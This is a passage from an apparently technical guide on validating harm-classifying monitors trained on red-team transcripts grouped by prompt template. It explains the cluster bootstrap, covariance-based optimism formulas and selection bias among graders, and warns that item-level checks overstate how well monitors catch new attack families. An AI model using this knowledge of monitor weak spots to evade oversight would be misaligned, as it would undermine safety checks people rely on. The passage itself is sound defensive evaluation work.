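| 21 Asian, new | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.83 |

The pooled figure fell by 0.06, while the within-centre mean fell by only 0.02. Some of the pooled fall may come from the mix of patients rather than optimism. In Europe 21% of patients had no motor response, compared with 4% in Asia, and a model can easily rank such severe cases above mild ones.

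Both measures make sense for known and new clusters, so a report has to state the measure as well as the target. Wynants and colleagues recommend choosing the measure based on where people will use the predictions. A monitor with one threshold for all traffic has to rank transcripts across families, which calls for pooled AUC. If an operator runs the monitor behind a single application whose prompts all share a template, the within-family figure is more relevant, but it is also harder to estimate. A cluster of 25 transcripts is small, and van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) warn in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* that C indexes can be too extreme in small clusters.

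### Sampling, labels and errors

People call data clustered when the collector sampled whole groups, when outcomes within a group are alike, or when a model's errors within a group are alike. Any of these can be true without the others.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the decision to adjust standard errors depends on how the researcher sampled units or assigned treatments, not on correlations in the data. For sampling, the question is whether the population of interest contains clusters that are missing from the sample. They simulated a population of ten million units in 100 clusters, with a treatment that raised the outcome in half the clusters and lowered it in the rest. A random sample of about 100,000 units included all 100 clusters. The treatment and the residuals were each almost uncorrelated within clusters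 (0.001 for each), yet the clustered standard error was 0.100. The ordinary standard error, 0.004, was correct because no cluster was missing.

The target for a monitor depends on the same question. If an application will only ever use the team's 40 templates, no family is missing and the team should estimate performance on known families. If the 40 templates are a sample of what attackers might write, the team should estimate performance on new families. The team can't tell which case applies from correlations in the transcripts.

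The simulation also suggests why balanced labels give little reassurance that errors aren't clustered. Suppose every template produces equal numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts, but polite wording goes with harm in half the templates and with harmlessness in the other half. Labels from the same template are then no more alike than labels from different templates. But if the monitor gives politeness any weight, its errors will be concentrated in the templates where politeness indicates the opposite of how the monitor uses it. Conversely, if every template has a single label, labels within a template are perfectly correlated, but a monitor that judges the content well may still make only scattered errors.

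For monitors whose predictions are weighted sums of the labels they were fitted to, Rabinowicz and Rosset give a formula for how far ordinary cross-validation understates squared error on unrelated new clusters:

$$w_{cv} = \frac{2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{k}\sum_{j \neq k} h_{kj}\,\mathrm{Cov}(y_k, y_j).$$

Here $h_{kj}$ is the weight of item $j$'s label in the prediction for item $k$, and the covariance is between the two items' labels given the features. The bias is large when related items have similar labels and one item's label also has a large weight in the prediction for the other. Leaving family names out of the monitor's inputs does not remove the bias, because the families in the data still influence its fitted weights.

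### Hard cases

The same data can need different clusters for two products. If the team cares about how a monitor handles requests the team has not thought of, ten paraphrases of one request form one cluster, however different the wordings look. If the monitor's job is to catch a fixed list of forbidden requests in any wording, a new paraphrase of a listed request is a valid new item.

Several responses to one prompt form a smaller cluster inside the family. If the monitor reads only the prompt, five responses give it the same input five times, and a random split can put identical inputs on both sides. New responses to old prompts are an even easier test than new prompts from old families, and rarely the test that matters. Keeping whole families together also keeps the responses to each prompt together.

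Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, which is right for judging how much evidence a campaign that finds nothing provides about a model's safety. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one campaign that finds nothing shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. About 4,400 clean responses would provide the same evidence on a fixed benchmark where an unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time and a safe one 0.05%. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, but they show how badly an evaluator would overstate the evidence by counting 100 probes as 100 such trials.

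For someone fitting a monitor, the campaign is one cluster of 100 items. The bootstrap should draw the campaign whole, but the campaign can still contain more information than a single probe, because the attacker may have tried many different approaches. If the attacker could see the monitor's verdicts, they would have responded to a refitted monitor's different verdicts with different probes, which no resample contains.

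Families that are entirely harmful or entirely harmless contribute nothing to within-family AUC, because they contain no pair with different labels. If all 40 templates are like this, within-family AUC is undefined. Performance on known families is also nearly meaningless, because a monitor can get every label right by memorising which templates are harmful. The team has 1,000 transcripts but only 40 independent examples of the difference between harmful and harmless. Writing a closely matched harmless version of each harmful template, and keeping both in the same family, would make the within-family comparison possible.

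Finally, two red teams may take the same request from a public list. Yuval and Rosset treat a similar case, in which researchers measure the same entities on several days and want predictions for a known entity on a new day. The entity's effect carries over to the new day, but the effects of the earlier days do not. Likewise, a third team using the same list would bring known requests in an unfamiliar style. Holding out one team while leaving the other's copy of the request in the data imitates that situation well. If future teams will invent their own requests, the two copies have to stay together even though they come from different teams. Items that belong to two groupings also complicate the resampling.

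## The cluster bootstrap correction, step by step

The cluster bootstrap correction is Harrell's algorithm, except that the analyst draws whole clusters instead of single items. Signorelli, Spitali and colleagues (2021) called it the cluster bootstrap optimism correction procedure in *Penalized regression calibration*, where they needed it for a medical model with several measurements from each patient.

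### The procedure for repeated measurements

Signorelli and colleagues wanted to predict when patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, would lose the ability to walk. They had one to five blood samples from each patient, with readings from 240 antibodies. They built their model in three stages. First, they fitted a line to each protein's level over time, with a separate starting level and slope for each patient. Second, they used those starting levels and slopes to summarise each patient. Third, they put the summaries into a penalised Cox model, which predicts the time until an event and shrinks the regression coefficients to limit overfitting.

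The analyst draws $n$ patient identifiers with replacement from the $n$ patients and collects all the measurements of each drawn patient. Following Harrell's algorithm, the analyst then refits all three stages to each resample, scores the refitted model on the resample and on the original data, and subtracts the average difference between the two scores from the apparent C index. Signorelli and colleagues give 100 or 200 as the typical number of resamples.

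Drawing patients instead of blood samples makes a patient with several samples much more likely to be missing from a resample. The 93 patients in the study had 174 usable blood samples. If the analyst drew individual samples, a patient with three would be missing from only about 5% of resamples, whereas each patient is missing from about 37% when the analyst draws patients.

To score a refitted model on the original patients, the analyst has to summarise those patients using the lines fitted to the resample. The usual R packages couldn't do this for new data, so Signorelli and colleagues supplied the formulas and a package, pencal. Similarly, if a team rescales or compresses a monitor's features before fitting, it has to compute that transformation on the resample and apply it unchanged to the original transcripts.

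### How much the correction changed the scores

In one simulation by Signorelli and colleagues, survival depended on 4 of 10 hidden biological processes, with three noisy markers for each process. They generated 100 data sets of 300 patients and drew 100 resamples from each. For one version of their model, the correction lowered the median C index from 0.881 to 0.801 and the median time-dependent AUC from 0.978 to 0.908. The time-dependent AUC measures how well a model separates patients who have had the event by a given time from those who haven't.

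These corrections are large for a model with a penalty meant to limit overfitting. Signorelli and colleagues suspect that researchers often don't validate penalised models because they trust the penalty to prevent overfitting. A team that fits a penalised probe to thousands of activations could easily make the same mistake.

But a fall of 0.08 doesn't prove that 0.801 is right, because Signorelli and colleagues compared the corrected scores only with the uncorrected ones. Since the patients were simulated, they could have generated thousands more and scored the models on them, as Iba and colleagues did for the ordinary bootstrap. They also didn't try resampling single measurements, so we don't know how much of the 0.08 an item-level bootstrap would have found.

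For the real patients they used 500 resamples. Their three new models had 237 to 481 predictors, far more than the 93 patients. They fitted these models, and a simpler one that used only the first blood sample, with two kinds of penalty each. The eight resulting versions had corrected C indexes from 0.640 to 0.733. The best version beat the simpler model with the same penalty by 0.041. The paper gives only corrected scores for this comparison, so the size of the correction is unknown. The 0.733 is probably a little too high, because it is the highest of eight scores and the bootstrap corrected each version separately without repeating the choice among them.

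### One outcome per cluster, or one per item

Each patient in the muscular dystrophy study has one outcome, no matter how many blood samples they gave. But in red-teaming, each transcript has its own label, so the closest match to a patient is a template whose transcripts are all harmful or all harmless.

There is good evidence against separating a cluster's items when each cluster has one outcome, although it comes from cross-validation. *Quantifying the Optimism of Naive Cross-Validation for Binary Outcome Prediction* describes simulations of 20 to 150 subjects with repeated measurements and one yes-or-no outcome each. Holding out single measurements made the AUC too high by 0.039 to 0.204, depending on the settings. The error was larger with a higher ICC and with fewer subjects. Holding out whole subjects removed almost all of it. In real data from 101 very small newborns, the error was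 0.078 for severe eye disease, which 15 of them had, and 0.031 for eye disease of any severity, which 48 had. A monitor gains less by recognising a family that has both labels, so the error would probably be smaller for such families.

*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (TRIPOD-Cluster) is a medical guideline for data such as patients from several hospitals or studies. It is not intended for repeated measurements of the same people. A template that produces both harmful and harmless transcripts resembles a hospital more than a patient, so evidence from hospital data is more relevant.

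### Patients, hospitals or both

Bouwmeester, Moons and colleagues (2013), in *Internal validation of risk models in clustered data*, used simulated data to compare three ways of drawing the resample: patients only, clusters only, and clusters followed by patients within each drawn cluster. Broadly, drawing only patients or only clusters estimated optimism accurately, and drawing clusters was more accurate when there were many clusters or the ICC was high. The two-step scheme overestimated optimism. Bouwmeester and colleagues favoured drawing only clusters.

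The good result for patient-level resampling may not carry over to monitors, because clinical risk models usually have few predictors, which leaves little optimism to misjudge. TRIPOD-Cluster's explanatory paper cites the comparison but allows researchers to bootstrap either the whole data set or each cluster, so it doesn't settle the question either.

The two-step scheme fails even though it seems to imitate the data better. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Applied Nonparametric Bootstrap with Hierarchical and Correlated Data* advises analysts to imitate the process that produced the data as closely as possible. For a study that first picked hospitals and then picked patients in them, that seems to mean drawing with replacement at both levels, which the guide calls the multi-stage bootstrap.

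A very simple monitor shows what goes wrong. Suppose it gives every transcript the same harm score, the average of the scores it was fitted to. Its optimism in squared error on new families is twice the variance of that average. For $K$ families of $m$ transcripts and a total variance of $\sigma^2$, this is

$$2\sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho}{K} + \frac{1-\rho}{Km}\right).$$

The first term comes from differences between families and the second from differences between transcripts in a family. The bootstrap estimate is likewise twice the variance of the average across resamples. A family's average already depends on which 25 transcripts it contains, so drawing whole families reproduces both terms. Drawing transcripts again within each family counts the second term twice.

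With 40 families of 25, the expected values are as follows, in thousandths of $\sigma^2$. (They follow from the formula and are not results from Bouwmeester and colleagues.)

| ICC | True optimism | Drawing families | Drawing families, then transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 3.87 |
| 0.03 | 3.44 | 3.35 | 5.22 |
| 0.1 | 6.80 | 6.63 | 8.36 |
| 0.5 | 26.00 | 25.35 | 26.31 |

The two-step estimate is almost double the true value when transcripts in a family are unrelated, about 50% too high at an ICC of 0.03, and nearly right at 0.5. The scheme therefore does worst when clustering is weak, as it often is in hospital data. A real monitor also has weights on features that vary freely within a family. For those weights, the errors behave almost as if the transcripts were independent, so the estimate can be close to double the true value even when the ICC of the labels is high.

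A two-step resample of the team's data also contains only about 475 different transcripts, compared with about 637 when the team draws whole families. A flexible monitor refitted to fewer different transcripts will usually overfit more than the one the team deploys.

### The algorithm for a monitor

Suppose the team wants to know how its monitor will perform on new templates. With 1,000 transcripts from 40 templates, the procedure becomes:

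1. Build the monitor on all 1,000 transcripts, including any tuning, and record its apparent performance.
2. Draw 40 template names with replacement. For each draw, copy in all 25 transcripts from that template. Mark them with the template's name and with a new number for the draw.
3. Build a new monitor from the resample, repeating every choice from the selection of features to the threshold.
4. Score the new monitor on the resample and, without changing it, on the original 1,000 transcripts.
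5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few hundred times and average the differences.
6. Subtract the average from the apparent AUC, or add the average increase to an apparent error rate.

On average, a resample contains 25 or 26 of the 40 templates, some of them two or three times, and lacks the other 14 or 15. An item-level resample almost always contains all 40. The chance that none of a given template's 25 transcripts gets drawn is about one in 100 billion.

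### Tuning and thresholds

Each resample must repeat every choice, including how the monitor is tuned. The most tempting shortcut is to tune the monitor once on all the data and refit only the weights in each resample. Skipping steps like this is a common mistake. *Risk of bias in prognostic models of hospital-induced delirium for medical-surgical units*, a systematic review, found three studies that had used cross-validation or bootstrapping, and none had repeated all the steps of model development.

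Setting the threshold is one of those steps. In the earlier example, the threshold is set so that 5 of the 500 harmless transcripts raise an alarm, a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. If thresholds set by the same rule in each resample average 1.0% on the resamples and 1.9% on the original data, the corrected false-alarm rate is 1.9%.

Clustering makes such a threshold unstable. If all five false alarms come from one template, about 36% of resamples don't contain that template. In those resamples, the threshold falls until transcripts from other templates are flagged. An item-level bootstrap would omit all five transcripts in fewer than 1% of resamples, so the threshold would look much more stable than it is.

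### Copies of the same family

Many monitors have a setting, such as the strength of a penalty, that the team chooses by cross-validation. Inside the loop, the team repeats this cross-validation on a resample that contains copies. If the software divides the 40 draws at random into five folds, more than half of the held-out draws will have an exact copy in the data used for fitting. The monitor can then do well on them by memorising, so the cross-validation will tend to choose too weak a penalty. The original monitor was tuned on data without copies, so the bootstrap measures the optimism of a different and probably more overfitted procedure.

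To prevent this, the team should assign folds by the template's original name, so that all copies of a template land in the same fold. Signorelli and colleagues chose their penalties by cross-validation inside the loop, but they don't describe how they handled patients drawn more than once.

By contrast, *A Quick Tip for Cluster Bootstrap with the 'boot' Package* (2021) points out that a unit drawn several times needs a new identifier each time if the analyst computes anything per unit. In the muscular dystrophy model, two copies of a patient under one name would look like a single patient with twice as many blood samples, and the first stage would estimate that patient's line with too much confidence. For a monitor, the same problem affects cluster effects and within-family AUC. Two copies of a template under one name would contribute four times as many harmful–harmless pairs as the original,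 rather than twice as many. Step 2 therefore labels each transcript with the template's name, which the team uses to assign folds, and the draw number, which it uses for everything it computes per family.

### Uneven resamples and missing classes

With 25 transcripts in every family, each resample has exactly 1,000 transcripts. If half the families had 10 transcripts and half had 40, the original total would still be 1,000, but most resamples would have between about 800 and 1,200. Uneven sizes do little harm as long as the team divides by the actual size of the resample. One huge family is worse, because the results depend mainly on how often that family gets drawn.

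A resample can also lack one of the labels, which leaves AUC undefined. This hardly ever happens when most families contain both labels. But if all the harmful transcripts come from 2 of the 40 families, about 13% of resamples will contain no harmful transcripts. If the team throws those resamples away, the rest will, on average, contain too many harmful transcripts.

The usual alternative is to stratify by drawing separately from the families with harmful transcripts and from the rest. *Discriminating malignancy of pulmonary nodules*, a study of a blood test for lung cancer in 149 patients, used 1,000 stratified resamples, though its patients were not clustered. Stratifying guarantees that both labels appear in every resample, but it doesn't add information. With two harmful families, for example, half of the resamples would contain only one of them.

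Pooled AUC can bias the optimism estimate even when the monitor is never refitted. In the original data, one harmful–harmless pair in 40 comes from a single family. In a resample, about one in 20 does, because transcripts in one copy of a family also form pairs with those in its other copies. Pairs from the same family are usually harder to rank. Suppose a monitor has an AUC of 0.92 for pairs from different families and 0.70 for pairs from the same family, and every family has the same mix of labels. Its pooled AUC is 0.914 on the original data but averages 0.909 on the resamples. Its estimated optimism is therefore −0.005, although it should be zero for a fixed monitor. With only 10 families, the estimate would be −0.02.

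The team can remove most of this bias by also scoring its original monitor on every resample and subtracting the average change in that monitor's AUC from the estimated optimism. If the ordinary estimate is 0.030 and the original monitor's AUC falls by 0.005 on average, the adjusted estimate is 0.035. The procedure by Signorelli and colleagues does not include this adjustment, but it requires no additional refitting. It should also make the estimate less noisy, since an easy or hard resample affects the original and refitted monitors similarly.

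### The cost of refitting

The procedure is fast for a logistic regression with 20 features. If the team chooses among ten penalties by five-fold cross-validation, each new monitor takes 51 fits, and 500 resamples take 25,500. At a hundredth of a second per fit, that is about four minutes. The same plan would take almost three years for a classifier that takes an hour to train on one graphics processor.

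Some monitors can be refit faster without changing the result. The language model under a probe stays the same, so the team can store its activations once and refit only the probe. Linear regression is easier still because its coefficients depend on the data only through sums of products. The analyst can compute each family's contribution to those sums once, then add the contributions up for each resample. *Fast Cluster Bootstrap Methods for Linear Regression Models* (MacKinnon, 2021) gives efficient algorithms for this kind of bootstrap. Logistic regression has no such sums, but it usually converges quickly if each refit starts from the original weights.

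If the classifier is too large to refit hundreds of times, the most defensible compromise is to use fewer resamples. If the differences vary between resamples with a standard deviation of 0.03, the average of 500 has a standard error of about 0.001, and the average of 50 about 0.004. With only 40 families, the sampling error of the AUC is almost certainly larger than 0.004. Keeping the tuning fixed would reduce computation by a factor of 51 in this example, but the corrected score would still include any optimism that came from the tuning. If even 50 refits are too many, the team can divide the families into ten groups and cross-validate, which takes ten refits.

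The refits also yield a second estimate with almost no extra computation. The lung study reported an out-of-bag estimate, which averages each patient's predictions over only the refitted models whose resamples left that patient out. The study treated this as its main result and described it as more conservative than both the apparent and the optimism-corrected scores. For the team's monitor, each template would be missing from about 180 of 500 resamples, so about 180 refitted monitors could score it.

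The out-of-bag estimate avoids the overlap in step 4 between the data used for fitting and for scoring, but it has two biases that work in opposite directions. Each refitted monitor has learned from fewer different templates than the deployed one, which makes the estimate too low. Averaging predictions over 180 monitors pushes the estimate up, because the average is often better than any one monitor and the team will deploy only one. The team can avoid this second bias by computing each refitted monitor's AUC on the templates it has not seen, then averaging those AUCs instead of the predictions.

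## When a monitor has few fitted parameters

Resampling whole families takes no more computation than resampling single transcripts, but it doesn't always change the optimism estimate. For a monitor with a few weights fitted by least squares, algebra gives the optimism exactly. The item-level bootstrap may estimate only an eighth of it, get it about right, or overstate it, depending on how strongly the features and the labels each cluster by family.

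### The covariance formula

Suppose reviewers have given each of the team's 1,000 transcripts a harm score, and the team predicts the score with a weighted sum of $p$ features, fitted by ordinary least squares. The team wants to estimate the squared error on a second set of transcripts that have the same features but come from new families.

Let $y_i$ be the score of item $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the monitor's prediction and $y_i'$ the score of the item's counterpart in the second set. The two scores have the same mean and variance, so after expanding the squares only the products with the prediction remain:

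$$\mathbb{E}(y_i' - \hat{y}_i)^2 - \mathbb{E}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(y_i - y_i')\,\hat{y}_i\right] = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y}_i, y_i).$$

The last step works because the new score is independent of the prediction. Averaging over the items gives Efron's covariance formula, in which expected optimism is $\frac{2}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y}_i, y_i)$. The University of Michigan's *Degrees of freedom in (statistical) learning* gives the derivation and notes that the formula holds for any features, any errors with mean zero and any prediction rule. The formula does not require the items to be independent of each other.

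Least-squares predictions are weighted sums of the observed scores, $\hat{y} = Hy$, where $H = X(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}$ and $X$ is the table of features, with one row per item and one column per feature. Statisticians call $H$ the hat matrix because it puts the hat on $y$. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the weight of item $j$'s score in the prediction for item $i$, and its diagonal entries add up to $p$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has $\sigma^2$ on the diagonal, $\rho\sigma^2$ for two items from the same family and zero for items from different families. Here $\sigma^2$ and $\rho$ describe the part of the score that the features don't explain. Putting these into the formula gives

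$$\text{optimism} = \frac{2}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma) = \frac{2\sigma^2 p}{n} + \frac{2\rho\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{\substack{i \neq j \\ \text{same family}}} H_{ij},$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Rabinowicz and Rosset give the version with the trace and compare it with their correction for cross-validation, which needs only the terms for pairs of different items. The first term on the right is the usual result for independent items, and the second is the contribution of the families.

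The item-level bootstrap estimates only the first term. If $r_i$ is the residual, the score minus the prediction, the two bootstraps estimate approximately

$$\text{item-level: } \frac{2}{n}\sum_i H_{ii}\,r_i^2, \qquad \text{cluster: } \frac{2}{n}\sum_{g}\sum_{i,j \in g} H_{ij}\,r_i r_j,$$

with $g$ running over the families. (This comes from applying Efron's weights to least squares, not from a published result.) When the analyst draws single items, two relatives turn up in a resample almost independently of each other, so the products of their residuals average out. When the analyst draws families, relatives always turn up together and the products stay in. Clustered standard errors are built from the same kind of products.

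### Features that follow the families

Some features are the same for every transcript in a family, such as the language of the template or whether it asks the model to play a role. If all $p$ features are like this, every transcript in a family gets the same prediction, and each of its relatives' scores has as much weight in that prediction as its own. For equal families of $m$ items, the sum in the formula is then $(m-1)p$, and

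$$\text{optimism} = \frac{2\sigma^2 p}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

This is the result for independent items multiplied by the design effect.

At the other extreme, the team could subtract the family's average from every feature, so that the features vary only within families. The weights $H_{ij}$ then add up to zero within each family. The relatives' weights cancel the item's own weight, the sum is $-p$, and

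$$\text{optimism} = \frac{2\sigma^2 p}{n}\,(1 - \rho).$$

A family effect raises or lowers all 25 scores by the same amount, so features that sum to zero within the family cannot fit it.

Most features lie in between. Let $\rho_x$ be the correlation of a feature between items of the same family, averaged over the $p$ features. (If the features are correlated with each other, the average has to be over uncorrelated combinations of them.) The factor is $1 + (m-1)\rho\rho_x$, which includes both extremes. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the same expression as an approximation for how much clustering inflates the variance of a regression coefficient. The two agree because optimism in least squares is twice the average variance of the predictions, and that variance comes from the variance of the coefficients.

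For a monitor with 10 weights and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the formula gives these values, which are calculations and not experimental results:

| Features | $\rho_x$ | Optimism, $\rho = 0.1$ | Optimism, $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant within each family | 1 | 0.068 | 0.164 |
| Partly shared within families | 0.3 | 0.034 | 0.063 |
| Weakly shared within families | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Unrelated to the families | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
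| Varying only within families | −1/24 | 0.018 | 0.014 |

The item-level bootstrap estimates the optimism at about 0.020 in every row. With family-constant features and an ICC of 0.3, the monitor's apparent squared error averages 0.918 and its error on new families averages 1.082. The item-level correction raises the apparent error only to about 0.938. In the last row, the ICC is also 0.3, but the item-level bootstrap overstates the optimism by more than 40%.

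A high ICC alone does not make the item-level bootstrap fail, because the features must also follow the families. The bootstrap can also fail when the ICC is low. Cameron and Miller describe the economist Brent Moulton's regression of earnings for 18,946 workers in 49 American states, where the errors had a within-state correlation of only 0.032. With an average of 387 workers per state, the variance of the coefficient on any state-level variable was still about 13.3 times what the usual formula gave.

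Nearly every monitor has at least one family-constant column, the intercept. With an intercept and nine features that vary only within families, the optimism at $\rho = 0.3$ is 0.029, so the item-level bootstrap estimate is still somewhat too low.

Templated prompts are probably nearer the top of the table than most medical data. If the template's fixed text makes up most of each prompt, features computed from the prompt will hardly vary within a family. Features of the response may vary more, since a model can refuse one version of a request and answer another. The team can compute $\rho_x$ for each feature before running any bootstrap.

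All these figures are for new families. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2021), in *Trees-Based Models for Correlated Data*, give a more general penalty, $\frac{2}{n}\mathrm{tr}\left(H[\mathrm{Var}(y) - \mathrm{Cov}(y^*, y)]\right)$, where $y^*$ stands for the new scores. If the new transcripts come from the known families, the subtraction removes the covariance due to family effects. The optimism is then $(2\sigma^2p/n)(1-\rho)$ whatever the features are, which is 0.014 at an ICC of 0.3. The item-level bootstrap is cautious in this case because it overestimates the optimism.

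### Evidence from shoppers and patients

Purchases from a shop's Black Friday sale show the effect family-constant features can have. In their paper on cross-validation, Rabinowicz and Rosset fitted models to all the purchases of 100 customers, then tested how well the models predicted what 900 other customers would spend on a purchase. They repeated this 50 times. The smallest model used only the product category, which changes from one purchase to the next. The larger models added features such as age, gender and occupation, which are the same for all of a customer's purchases.

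Ordinary cross-validation, which holds out single purchases, underestimated the error and ranked one of the larger models first, although the smallest model was the most accurate on new customers. After Rabinowicz and Rosset added their covariance correction, the smallest model ranked first in cross-validation too. Ordinary cross-validation could similarly mislead a team that adds template-level features to its monitor, even if the team never looks at the apparent score.

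The correction was also right on average in their simulations. With 400 observations in eight clusters, the corrected estimate averaged 60.1 and the true error was 60.0, whether they supplied the variances or estimated them from the data. But the estimate's standard deviation across data sets was 12 to 13, about a fifth of the true error.

More recent theory covers ridge regression, which shrinks the weights and can handle many more features. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, prove that generalised cross-validation fails to predict the error on new data when the training items are correlated. The method divides the apparent error by $(1 - \mathrm{tr}(H)/n)^2$, so it ignores the covariance between items. For the monitor with family-constant features and an ICC of 0.3, it would give about 0.937 instead of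 1.082, almost the same mistake as the item-level bootstrap. Atanasov and colleagues also derive a corrected version for when the analyst knows the correlations.

A medical simulation study seems at first to contradict this. In *A simulation study of sample size...*, Wynants, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2015) fitted multilevel logistic regressions to clustered patients and tested them on external data. They measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread of predicted risks is right and below 1 when the predictions are too extreme, as they usually are after overfitting.

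| Events per variable | ICC | Median calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0.72 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.85 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.96 |

Wynants and colleagues found that the number of events per variable mattered a great deal and the amount of clustering hardly at all. They recommend at least 10 events per variable, and up to 50 when the analyst selects variables.

The formula suggests an explanation. Most patient characteristics vary far more within hospitals than between them, so $\rho_x$ is small and the factor stays near 1 even at an ICC of 20%. That would also fit the good results for drawing single patients in the comparison by Bouwmeester and colleagues. A multilevel model also estimates the hospital effects separately, and an error that shifts all of a hospital's predictions equally needn't change the slope much. The slope is also an imperfect measure of optimism, because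 Wynants and colleagues found in their later study of ignored clustering that it can differ from 1 for reasons other than overfitting or underfitting.

The recommendation would be dangerous for a monitor whose features are constant within each family. With 500 harmful transcripts and 10 weights, the team has 50 events per variable, the highest level in the study. But such a monitor learns only from the family averages, so 40 families give it four data points per weight.

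### Limits of the formula

The formula assumes that the new transcripts have the same features as the old ones, but new families usually have new features. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) reports a result by Rosset and Tibshirani for new features. With normally distributed data, the factor 2 in the penalty becomes $2 + (p+1)/(n-p-1)$. For $n = 1{,}000$ independent items and $p = 10$ weights, the change is negligible. If the features are constant within each family, $n$ is instead the number of families, 40. The factor is then 2.38, and the optimism at an ICC of 0.3 rises from 0.164 to about 0.195.

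Unequal family sizes increase the inflation factor further when the features are constant within families. Cameron and Miller replace $m - 1$ with the average size minus one, plus the variance of the sizes divided by their average. If half the team's families had 10 transcripts and half had 40, the average would still be 25, but this term would rise from 24 to 33. At an ICC of 0.3, the inflation factor would rise from 8.2 to 10.9.

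Yes-or-no labels and logistic regression need a different version of the penalty. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* gives one for deviance, an error measure based on the logarithm of the predicted probability. In large samples of independent items, the sum of the covariances should be close to the number of parameters. In simulations based on 200 transplant patients, a logistic regression with 17 parameters had a sum of about 23, so counting parameters would have understated the optimism by about a quarter even without clusters. The team can therefore use the least-squares results as a guide to when clustering matters for its real monitor, but it has to refit the monitor to estimate the size of the correction. The formula doesn't extend to AUC.

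The simple expressions also apply only to linear fits. Efron's covariance formula still holds for a decision tree or a neural network, but no fixed matrix $H$ maps the scores to predictions, so the result no longer depends only on $p$, $\rho$ and $\rho_x$. A flexible monitor can combine inputs that look harmless individually into features that are constant within each family.

### Choosing the best of ten graders

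Optimism from selection follows a different formula. Suppose the team picks the best of ten wordings for its automatic grader's instructions. Suppose also that the grader would agree with the reviewers 80% of the time in the long run under each wording, and that its errors under different wordings are independent.

On 1,000 independent items, each measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/1000}$, or 1.26 percentage points. The highest of ten independent normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top grader's measured accuracy is about 1.9 points too high. If each grader's mistakes cluster by family with an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 8.2, which multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{8.2}$ and raises the optimism to 5.6 points. Selection optimism grows only with the square root of the design effect because it is proportional to a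 standard error, whereas the optimism of a least-squares fit is proportional to a variance.

Calculations of this kind have worked well in practice. In the experiments in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a program repeatedly rewrote a prompt, scored several versions on 8 to 256 items, and kept the best. The winner's advantage was larger on those items than on held-out items. In nine settings, the gap was about as large as a simple model of the noise implied.

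The 5.6-point inflation is close to a worst case, because ten wordings for the same language model will fail on many of the same transcripts. Shared mistakes raise or lower all ten scores together and don't affect which wording scores highest. If every pair of measured accuracies has correlation $r$, the inflation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-r}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to 2.8 points. If the clustering comes entirely from families that are hard for every grader, and the remaining mistakes are independent, the inflation is only 1.6 points, less than without clustering. Clustering increases the inflation most when the graders fail on different families, for instance when one wording does badly on role-play and another on translated requests.

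*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much picking the best of many models inflates the top score on a leaderboard. It uses results for 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. If all the models were equally good and made independent mistakes, the top score would be almost 5 points too high. The paper's estimate for the two leaders, which were tied at 79.2%, is only 0.9 points, because many of the models were never serious contenders and models tend to fail on the same tasks. Even so, 7 of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. The paper's theory assumes independent tasks, but other resampling schemes that allow for dependent tasks gave broadly similar adjustments on SWE-bench.

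Near-ties cause a problem that drawing whole families doesn't solve. The ten graders are equal in the population, but in the data set one of them is ahead by luck, and the bootstrap treats that lead as real. For ten equal graders with normal errors, the cluster bootstrap finds on average only $1/\sqrt{2}$ of the inflation, or 3.9 of the 5.6 points. The item-level bootstrap finds 0.6. (Both figures are calculations for this example.)

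Xu and colleagues address this by drawing fewer tasks than the data set contains and scaling the result back to the full size. The extra noise in the smaller resamples outweighs the accidental leads. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench, this reduced the winner's average inflation from 1.41 to 0.21 points. The method would help the team less. Under the rule Xu and colleagues used for SWE-bench, the team would draw 27 of its 40 families, and the correction would account for about 4.3 of the 5.6 points.

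Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, weight the candidate prompts instead of picking a single winner. They freeze a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly split a separate set of items in two, using one part to set each prompt's weight and the other to score the weighted mixture. Their theory covers smooth weights like these, but picking a single winner would require either smoothing or a clear margin between the candidates. With the setting in their main experiments, two prompts that score 80% and 82% get nearly equal weights, so the result is closer to the shortlist's average than to the performance of the prompt a team would deploy. They also assume independent items, so a team with prompt families would have to split and reweight whole families.

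The team could instead choose the grader on 20 families and score it on the other 20. This split removes the selection optimism, but with 500 transcripts and a design effect of 8.2, the new score has a standard error of 5.1 points, almost as large as the bias the split removes.

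## When the monitor can recognise the prompt family

A monitor with more than a few weights can identify which template a transcript came from and reuse what it learned about that template, but this is useless on a new template. The item-level bootstrap misses nearly all of the resulting optimism, and even the cluster bootstrap can miss more than half of it.

A monitor can recognise a prompt's template without being given its name, because the template's fixed wording affects the features. A linear probe with 4,096 inputs can usually fit the average score of each of 40 families separately. The team's logistic regression has only 20 weights, so it cannot set 40 averages independently.

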